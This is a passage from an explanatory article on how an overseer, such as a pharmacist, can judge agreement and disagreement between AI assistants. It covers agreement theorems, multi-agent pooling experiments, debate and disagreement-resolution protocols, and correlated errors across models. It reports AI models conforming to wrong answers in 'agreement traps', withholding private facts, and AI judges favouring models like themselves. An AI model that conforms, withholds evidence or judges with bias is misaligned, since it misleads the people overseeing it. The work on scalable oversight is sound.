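3. A says 1/2 again. In case 3, A would by now have been certain that the regulator hadn't withdrawn the tablet, so B can rule out case 3.
4. B says 1/2, and they agree.

A's unchanged answer convinced B. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that such an exchange always reaches agreement in a finite number of steps, provided that each person's information has only finitely many possible values. They also showed that, for any number n, two people might repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. A few steps without a change therefore don't prove that the priors differ.

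The same two economists later proved, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that almost any finite series of stated probabilities could come from two ideal Bayesians. The only exceptions are series where one speaker claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. An overseer who sees only a transcript of A's and B's probabilities therefore can't tell whether the two systems reasoned well, and needs to see the evidence.

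Two systems can also agree without using all their evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely connector types, each agent gives a 50% probability that the right one arrived. They agree from the start and could repeat "50%" forever, although telling each other the connector types would settle the question.

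Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If 51% of connectors were of one type, each agent's probability would be 51% or 49%, and the other agent could tell from it which type the first had seen. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong makes the same point with slightly loaded dice. It adds that to agree in this way, each side must work out what the other has seen, rather than compromise on a number in between. If a language model rounded 51% to 50%, the other system could no longer tell which type it had seen.

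Aaronson (2005) showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with the same prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 multiplied by some constant. The number doesn't depend on how much the two people know. Computation is a bigger obstacle. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical.

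### Relaxing the assumptions

Language models aren't ideal Bayesians, and two different models don't share a prior. Later work has weakened both assumptions.

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace the assumption of ideal reasoning with a condition on the track record. Each day, a model and a person take turns stating a numerical prediction, then see the outcome. On the days when the person said 0.4 and the model replied 0.7, the outcomes must average 0.7. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for the person's replies. If both sides meet this condition, they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either side's first ones. An overseer can check this condition without knowing anyone's prior, but needs a long series of predictions and outcomes,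 which the pharmacist doesn't have for one tablet.

*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies when agreement also means that the parties have combined their information. It shows that two ideal Bayesians who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear formula, which adds up separate contributions from what each of them knows. The connector example is consistent with this because a match depends on the combination of the two types, so the best linear formula would also give 50%.

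*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that there is a limit to how far apart two parties' probabilities can be even when the parties have only approximate common knowledge of them, for example because messages are noisy.

Agreement is harder to reach when the agents start with different priors. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a shared prior and lets the agents find one through their messages. For two agents and one task, the guarantee requires on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. Twenty yes-or-no facts already give more than a million states. Aaronson's bound has no D term, so reconciling the priors can take far more messages than exchanging the evidence.

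### What language models leave out

These theorems don't show how language models behave when they talk to each other. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for recording how AI agents reach their decisions, says that applying Aumann's theorem to debates between models is a modelling assumption.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether models pool what they know, using hidden-profile tasks, which social psychologists designed for groups of people. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate to. All four know the same seven facts, which make the correct choice, North Hill, look bad. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows, for example, that a dam is about to release water. Only the four private facts together show that the routes to the other two places are dangerous.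 Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People, 3 tasks** | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, 3 tasks** | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| **15 models, 65 tasks** | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1% after discussion, while GPT-5 Nano didn't improve at all. Longer discussions didn't reliably help, as GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% at 20. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which improved accuracy by about 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

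The agents mostly failed to mention their private facts. When Li and colleagues attached each agent's complete information to its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew got them to only 46.7% on the three original tasks. A short procedure worked better, raising GPT-4.1 to 80.0% on the 18 tasks. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence before voting.

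GPT-4.1 wrote most of these tasks, which are designed to mislead, and the researchers kept only those it solved when given all the facts and failed when given only some. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% after discussion on the full set but only 17.3% on the 18 tasks. The percentages therefore don't show how often two assistants would fail to pool their evidence in ordinary use. But giving the assistants all the facts has such a large effect that an overseer shouldn't rely on them to share what they have.

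Chu and Shen separate three ways in which an exchange can fail, using small open models and artificial tasks with known answers.

**The message can't convey the evidence.** When two agents compared an order with a product and exchanged only probabilities, the best possible way of combining them gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents shared the specifications, the models got all 60 right. Probabilities were enough in a different task, where three agents each had an independent sensor reading. This resembles the pooling example, in which anyone who knows that B started from even odds can work out from 0.06 that there were two "no" reports.

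**The sender picks the wrong facts.** One agent had a manual of service decisions, and another knew which error code mattered. When the agent with the manual could send only a short message, the facts it chose led to the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent named the code first, they led to the right answer in all 100. So B will probably send more useful passages if it knows the dispute is about a licence number.

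**The receiver misuses the evidence.** One Qwen model received a complete, compactly coded table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right. If B still says no after receiving the notice, B may have misread it.

### Looking for the disputed premise

An overseer can also ask the assistants to find exactly where they disagree. A and B may both accept the withdrawal notice but disagree about whether its licence number belongs to this brand. The pharmacist can then settle this by checking the packet.

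*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which two models read each other's arguments and look for the premise or step of reasoning that causes their disagreement. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and the discussion can last up to five turns. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives the final answer. The paper compares this procedure with debate, in which each model must defend its original answer to the end.

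They used 620 disagreements over expert-level questions, between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking:

| | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| **No help** | 19.6% |
| **Debate** | 49.2% |
| **Separate arguments from both models, with no exchange** | 57.0% |
| **Disagreement resolution** | 62.1% |

In this comparison, one of the two answers was always correct, and the researchers assumed that the models were honest. An overseer can't count on either condition. If A and B are both wrong, a procedure that only lets each model keep its answer or take the other's can't be expected to produce the correct answer.

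The gain over debate is also weak evidence of the judge's ability, because the judge accepted the models' joint answer in all but 2 of 607 cases. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, so their discussion nearly always decided the result. Always taking the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure. Claude and Kimi were the stronger models in their pairs on all three sets of questions, so a short test could have identified them. Discussion raised accuracy to 67.6% for GLM and Kimi, compared with 64.9% for Kimi alone. For GPT-4o and Claude, accuracy after discussion was only 56.5%, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone.

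The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In every case, one of the two models had started with the right answer, yet the judge was right in only about 38% of cases after the discussion. In most of the others, the model that was right had adopted the other's wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

Debate may help people more than it helps weak AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) found that reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that drop. A pharmacist who can follow the arguments may therefore learn more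 from reading both sides than from asking a small model to judge them.

### Why convergence can mislead

Two assistants can agree after an exchange without either having learned anything relevant. B may simply conform, adopting A's answer just because A gave it. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its turns, going from wrong to right in about 50% of turns and from right to wrong in 36%. A changed answer was therefore only weak evidence that it had found a mistake.

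*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found that models which exchanged messages usually reached a consensus, but that the consensus depended mainly on the subject and the models' own biases and hardly at all on their initial opinions. If A and B drift to the same habitual answer, the exchange has hidden their disagreement rather than resolved it. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested eight models in simulated populations of agents, and with four of the models, the populations confidently adopted false claims.

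A skilful argument can win even if it is wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. When a single AI adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of the people who had started with the right one kept it. With advisers on both sides, overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Carro and colleagues also found that, in panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true in diverse panels.

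Finally, A and B may start with the same error or trust the same false document. The models that accepted planted sentences almost every time would also have agreed with each other, and sharing the planted sentence would only have confirmed their false answer. Models' errors are often correlated in this way, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Passing on evidence without the verdict

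To separate evidence from conformity, the pharmacist can give B what A found without revealing what A concluded. This works best in a new chat with search off, using the original pages. A summary written by A might carry its verdict or omit an inconvenient passage. In these invented results, B answers ten times in each set-up:

| What B receives | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| **Its own documents** | 1 |
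| **Its own and A's documents** | 9 |
| **Its own documents and A's verdict** | 2 |
| **Its own and A's documents, with a false note that A said no** | 8 |

A's documents changed B's answer, while A's verdict alone had hardly any effect. If B had answered yes eight times after seeing only the verdict, its agreement would have added almost no evidence beyond A's original answer. The pharmacist should run the same test on A with B's documents, which may include a later notice that reverses the withdrawal.

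If A and B still disagree after reading all the same documents, the pharmacist can ask each for the one fact that would change its answer, before either sees the other's reasoning. If they agree, the pharmacist should still check the notice on the regulator's own website, in case both have read the same forgery.

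## What does disagreement or agreement say about who is wrong?

The regulator's website can settle the question about the tablet, but many questions have no such source. An overseer who has only the answers can compare repeated answers from one model or answers from different models. Asking one model repeatedly shows how unsure it is, but misses any mistake it makes every time, because a model that learned something false can repeat it as consistently as something true. Another model may have learned something different, so its answer can expose the mistake. This is one reason researchers put the same question to an ensemble, a group of models whose answers they compare or combine.

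### Uncertainty within and between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into three measures. To score model A, they collect several answers from A and several from other models. Software then rates how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, from 0 to 1:

within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between two of A's answers

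total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between one of A's answers and one of another model's

between-model uncertainty = total uncertainty − within-model uncertainty

The last measure resembles the engine penalty, which averages the same gap over both systems. Here are some invented yes-or-no cases, with 1 for a match and 0 for a conflict as before:

| | A says yes | B says yes | Within A | Total | Between, for A |
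|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each repeats a different answer** | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Both waver** | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **They usually conflict** | 90% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| **Both repeat the same answer** | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A always gives one answer and B always gives another, A looks perfectly certain by itself, and only the comparison with B shows that at least one of them is wrong. When both vary their answers, A's answers already show all the uncertainty, so comparing them with B's adds nothing. When both repeat the same answer, every measure is 0, even if the answer is false.

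Hamidieh and colleagues tested the measures on five models with seven to nine billion parameters, each from a different developer. The ten tasks included trivia, school mathematics, translation and summarising. Each method could use ten answers per question, either ten from one model or two from each of the five. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

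Between-model uncertainty was best at identifying errors when a model was consistent with itself. Among the third of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had higher between-model uncertainty than right ones. This difference was still clear in the most consistent 5% of answers, but it faded as within-model uncertainty rose. Some earlier methods consulted a second model only when the first gave inconsistent answers, so they would have skipped these cases.

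Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than within-model uncertainty on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15. On short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The practical gain can be small. If an overseer discards the 20% of trivia answers with the highest within-model uncertainty, 69.0% of the rest are right, compared with 70.2% using total uncertainty. Using between-model uncertainty alone, only 61.8% are right, so it can't replace repetition. Between-model uncertainty is also a poor guide for tasks such as summarising, where two good answers can differ.

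### One model's surprise at another's answer

A method from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, needs only one answer from A. B reads the question and A's answer, and software records the probability that B would have given each token of it. The score is called cross-model perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

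If B assigns A's one-word answer a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. At a probability of 0.02, it rises to 50. In the paper's example, a Llama model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. A Qwen model assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags the error.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions without documents, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). The method fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. With one pair of models that were almost equally accurate at trivia, the score did worse than chance, at 0.42, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.85.

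This method's main advantage is that it takes less compute, because B reads the answer once and writes nothing. Having B answer the question itself and checking whether the answers match worked at least as well on every test, and far better on school mathematics (0.90 against 0.62). All the models in these experiments were small, and B was never less accurate than the model it checked. Part of the signal may therefore come from a better model disagreeing with a worse one, although the size of the accuracy gap made no difference on MMLU.

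All of these scores can indicate that an answer is doubtful, but not why the systems differ or which one is right. Total uncertainty between A and B is the same whichever one the overseer is scoring. Between-model uncertainty can differ, but only because one system answers more consistently. If A answers yes 90% of the time and B 20%, A scores 0.56 and B 0.42, but A's higher score doesn't make it more likely to be wrong. To choose between them, the overseer needs other evidence, such as a track record. If A is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and B on 80%, and their errors are independent, A is right in 83% of their disagreements.

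Adding a third assistant, C, helps identify the wrong answer only if the majority is right. If A and C always say yes and B always says no, B's total uncertainty is 1, while A's and C's are 0.5, because the measure is only counting votes.

### The structure of a disagreement

A vote of three to two looks the same whether the two dissenters noticed an important fact or misread the question. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, tried to tell such cases apart. Five copies of one Qwen model answered 2,750 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, each in a different role, such as devil's advocate. When they disagreed, the same model read all five arguments and scored six features:

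- how far the majority and the minority relied on the same evidence
- how much new information the minority introduced
- how strong the minority's argument was
- how certain the majority sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the arguments diverged at the start, in the middle or only at the conclusion

A statistical formula, fitted to questions with known answers, combined these scores with the vote count to estimate the probability that the majority was right. Its average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the vote count alone. Its probabilities were also closer to the actual accuracy, with an average error of 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.4. However, the vote count alone did better on a set of school science questions.

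Jiang argues that a majority is usually right when both sides share the evidence and diverge only at the conclusion, and less reliable when the minority makes a strong case with new information. The direct evidence is thin. In close votes on one set of yes-or-no questions, the majority was right 60% of the time when the two sides shared their evidence and diverged late, and 25% of the time when they shared little evidence, though only eight questions were in the second group. When Jiang removed features one at a time, leaving out how certain the majority sounded hurt performance most.

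Five copies of one model have also learned the same things, so the minority's "new information" could only be something the others had left out. Replacing two of the copies with a Llama model made the team disagree less often, but it raised the AUROC of plain vote counting from 0.80 to 0.88 on a test of common misconceptions. Disagreement between different models may therefore be more informative than disagreement between copies.

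The formula can't score a one-to-one split because it has no majority. The pharmacist can still apply the idea by reading the assistants' reasons. If B says no because of a later notice that A never received, that notice matters more than how many other assistants say yes.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose A and B are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. How much their agreement adds depends on how often they are wrong together:

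| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 81% | 87% |
| **Both wrong** | 1% | 7% |
| **They disagree** | 18% | 6% |
| **Chance they are right when they agree** | 98.8% | 92.6% |

A's answer alone has a 90% chance of being right. If B agrees, the chance rises to 98.8% when the two systems' errors are independent, but only to 92.6% when they share most of their errors.

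Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

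Accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to correct for accuracy. Error consistency does this with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement is now the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. The chance agreement is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies, here 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the shared-errors column, the observed agreement is 0.94, so error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67, compared with 0 for independent models.

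Error consistency treats two models as alike even when they choose different wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a measure that counts only matching answers as agreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, the paper found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison was limited to models from different developers.

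Shared errors also matter when an overseer asks a third model to decide between A and B. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

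### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Correcting for accuracy may not be enough. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each gets 50% of the hard half right, independently of the other. Each is 75% accurate, and they are both right or both wrong on 75% of the questions. The rate expected from their accuracy alone is 62.5%, so the formula gives an error consistency of 0.33, although the models have nothing in common except the questions.

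Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added question difficulty to the baseline, counting tempting wrong options as part of the difficulty. Most of the excess correlation between models then disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues. But nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for language models, so the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, any question that all of those models missed was treated as hard, and the correlation seemed to vanish. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why more capable models are more alike.

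This dispute matters less to an overseer than it might seem. The pharmacist doesn't know whether a question is hard for language models, so if A and B fail together on hard questions, their agreement is misleading whether or not they also share a bias.

Forecasts raise a similar problem of measurement. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 forecasting questions that had already been resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. A standard formula, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work of 1965, converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that would be equally informative:

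effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this gives 1.2 independent models. Spiro's figure of 1.3 is the limit for any number of such models. Even at a correlation of 0.5, ten models count as only 1.8, and no number of models can count as more than 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the same kind of limit for panels of AI judges.

But Spiro's correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters each picked numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though neither knows anything and they share no bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on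 average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

### When a majority vote helps

If three systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Even with independent errors, the majority can be less accurate than the best system if the others are much weaker. If one system is right 95% of the time and the other two 80%, the majority is right 94.4% of the time.

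*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without search. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't help is too strong. The models' average accuracy was about 74.6%, and an overseer who didn't already know that Gemini was the best would have done almost ten points better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The paper also notes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and suggests that the group collectively "knows" the answers. This figure means little, because 15 models guessing independently among four options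 would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

Smaller groups show a similar pattern. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every group of three from 30 models on 356 multiple-choice questions. Majority voting beat the group's best member in only 10.0% of groups. This comparison favours the single model, because Kim identified the best one from the same questions. When Kim chose the best model on half the questions and compared it with the majority on the other half, the figure rose to 18.7%. Groups whose members shared more errors gained less from voting, even after allowing for their accuracy, though the effect was modest.

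Averaging probabilities can work better than counting votes, because it takes into account how confident each system is. For squared errors, an exact rule applies:

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − their spread

If A gives an event a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.5, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their mean forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the spread, the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Because the spread can't be negative, the mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the models' average squared error, though here it is larger than A's. Averaging beats the best model only if the models are similarly accurate and their errors differ enough.

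*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combined AI forecasts for yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament. The best mix of five forecasts per question came from a specially trained model, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Taking every forecast from one model was never the best choice.

Asking one model many times can't replace asking a different one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, repeating the question makes the wrong answer more likely to be the most common. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to expert-level science questions. The most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of the sets, depending on the set-up. If GPT-4.1 had been equally accurate on every question and had spread its errors evenly, the most common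 answer would have been wrong in less than 1% of the sets in three of the four set-ups.

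## What should an overseer do once the cause is known?

Knowing the cause of a disagreement can reverse the choice of whom to trust. Here is an invented example. On yes-or-no questions about medicines, A is right 80% of the time and B 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

- A right and B wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- A wrong and B right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

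A is therefore right in 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% of their disagreements, and a pharmacist who knows nothing else should go with A. Now suppose A's answer came from an outdated page, and in such cases A is right only half the time while B is still right 70% of the time. The two products become 0.15 and 0.35, so A's chance of being right falls to 30%, and the pharmacist should go with B.

The overseer should switch from A to B only if the cause lowers A's accuracy below B's. If outdated pages lowered A's accuracy to 75%, A would still be right in 56% of the disagreements.

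These percentages average over two kinds of disagreement, one where A says yes and B says no, and the other where A says no and B says yes. They apply to each kind separately only if yes and no are equally likely to be correct before the systems answer. If regulators have withdrawn one in ten of the tablets in question, the 63% drops to 16% when A says yes and rises to 94% when A says no.

An overseer can also believe B without acting on B's answer. Suppose that dispensing a withdrawn tablet would be nine times as bad as needlessly holding one back. The pharmacist should hold the tablet back whenever the chance that it was withdrawn is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. If A says it was withdrawn and has a 30% chance of being right, B is probably correct, but the pharmacist should still hold the tablet back until someone checks.

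### If the documents differed

A model that never received the withdrawal notice hasn't shown poor judgement, so its track record is little help in judging this answer. The pharmacist should compare the documents by date, authority and independence, then give both assistants the whole set and ask the question again.

A document that one system found usually outweighs the other system's failure to find it. Even if B's search misses only 5% of withdrawal notices, it will sometimes find no notice for a withdrawn tablet. A genuine notice for a tablet that nobody has withdrawn should be much rarer.

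Counting pages can mislead because pages copy each other. Suppose six pages list the tablet as available and two report its withdrawal, but five of the six copied the same wholesaler's price list. The pages favor availability six to two, but the independent sources are evenly split, with two on each side. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that corrects for this when several AI agents share a memory. It averages the support from entries that repeat the same evidence, so extra copies add nothing. If too few independent sources remain, it traces an entry back to its origin or searches again in different words. The paper notes that independence depends on the question, since two entries from one source can be separate evidence for one question and repeat each other on another.

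Judging by date can fail too. An article published today may repeat last year's price list, and an official page may not yet show a recent change. If A and B agree after reading the pooled set, the pharmacist should not count their agreement as two confirmations, because both answers now depend on the same pages.

### If the instructions, history or memory differed

Here the pharmacist has to decide which context was relevant. A useful test is whether a fact would change the correct answer, as the country where the pharmacist works would. An answer deserves less trust if it changes with the pharmacist's politics or hope that the tablet is still on sale, because neither affects which answer is correct.

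An answer can be right for one user and wrong for others because of private facts about that user. An overseer who didn't know that B had a stored note placing the pharmacist in Canada would probably mark its "no" as an error. The overseer can add the country to the question, but should first check that Canada is the right one, since the pharmacist may have moved or be asking for a patient in Britain.

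If the developers' instructions caused the disagreement, the pharmacist can choose the instruction that fits the decision. An assistant told to flag every possible safety problem suits someone who can check a false alarm in two minutes much better than it suits a patient who might stop taking the tablet because of one.

### If it was chance or an ambiguous question

When the answers vary by chance, the overseer should repeat the question and consider how often the system gives each answer. Six yes answers out of ten are weak evidence for yes, even if the one the pharmacist saw first was firmly worded. Repeating the question won't correct an error the system makes every time.

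When a question is ambiguous, both answers may be correct, so the overseer should rewrite it. The new wording can be precise but still useless. "Has the regulator withdrawn every batch?" has a clear answer, but a pharmacist holding one box needs to know about that box. "May I dispense batch 4417 in Britain today?" is better because it matches the decision the pharmacist has to make.

### If the systems learned different things

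To settle a disputed fact, the pharmacist needs an outside source or each assistant's record on similar questions. No source can settle a dispute over a threshold, such as how many recalled batches count as a withdrawal, or over values, such as how much risk justifies a missed dose. The pharmacist has to decide these questions, then use whichever assistant follows that decision.

If there is no outside source to consult, the pharmacist faces an old problem in philosophy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other without first becoming an expert, and listed five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, appraisals of their expertise, and agreement from other experts.

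Judging by **arguments** works badly with AI systems. Goldman admits that a layperson can't check most of an expert's premises, but suggests that an expert who rebuts every objection, while the rival rebuts none, probably knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will beat a real expert who debates poorly. The problem is worse with language models. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, notes that people who write like physicists usually know some physics, whereas a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. The pharmacist should therefore ignore how fluent the argument is and look for a premise that anyone can check, such as the licence number on the packet.

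**Agreement** helps only if the new expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose A's yes has multiplied the odds of a withdrawal by 4, and a third assistant, C, also says yes:

new factor = 4 × (chance that C agrees if A is right / chance that C agrees if A is wrong)

If C agrees with A 90% of the time whether A is right or wrong, C's agreement adds no evidence and the factor stays at 4. If C agrees 90% of the time when A is right and 45% when A is wrong, the factor doubles to 8. Starting from even odds, that raises the probability of a withdrawal from 80% to 89%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Counting AI systems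 is still often a bad idea in practice, because different models often share errors.

**Appraisals** of human experts include degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalents for AI systems are benchmark scores and reports from outside evaluators. Levy objects that the layperson must then decide which appraisers to trust. Benchmarks partly avoid this objection when the questions and answers are public, because a specialist can inspect them. But a high score on medical exams doesn't show that a system finds last week's recalls.

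**Interests** may be easier to investigate in AI systems than in people. Goldman cites a review of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model earns no fees, but its developer has commercial and political interests and decides what to train it for, as Qwen's answers about Tiananmen Square suggest. Levy replies that both sides usually have some interest and that a layperson can't tell whose is worse. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* suggests that often every available expert may be biased. But an overseer can ask an AI system the same question 50 times about its developer's product and 50 times about a rival's, which would be hard to do with a human expert.

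**Track records** are perhaps the best evidence, according to Goldman. A layperson can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but can check on the day whether the astronomer was right. Levy answers that success is often harder to see. When new brake pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the car needed them.

Magnus doubts that a chatbot's record on one topic is much evidence of its reliability on another. In 2023, ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about risk in science and then give a false account of a closely related but obscure thesis. Magnus also notes that developers keep changing their systems, so a record may describe a version that no longer exists. That version of ChatGPT is now very old, but both problems can still arise. Magnus concludes that a chatbot can't be an authority, but the philosophy thesis *The Epistemic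 Limits of Large Language Models* holds that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances.

A useful record should therefore cover the same kind of question and the same version of each system. The pharmacist can build one quickly by asking both assistants about past withdrawals and looking up the answers. The cases where they disagreed are the most informative, and counting how often each assistant was right in those cases avoids assuming that their errors are independent. The record needs a fairly large number of disagreements, though. If A was right in 20 of 30, its true rate could be from about 50% to 84%.

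Levy concludes more broadly that these five criteria extend trust we already have but can't create it. Someone who trusts no medical source has nothing to check a track record against. The same limit applies to judging AI systems, but it is a smaller problem for the pharmacist, who already trusts the regulator and can test both assistants against its past notices.

### Letting a model settle the dispute

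The overseer can also have a model do the checking. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, had one model attempt each task ten times, then used the same model to check the attempts against the task's files. In their worked example, the model has to find a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, one gives 120 million from the final report, and all three give the currency as US dollars.

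1. A "disagreement resolver" looks for the check that best separates 100 from 120. It opens the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft.
2. A "consensus challenger" tests what the attempts have in common. It reads the source's metadata and finds that the currency should be euros.
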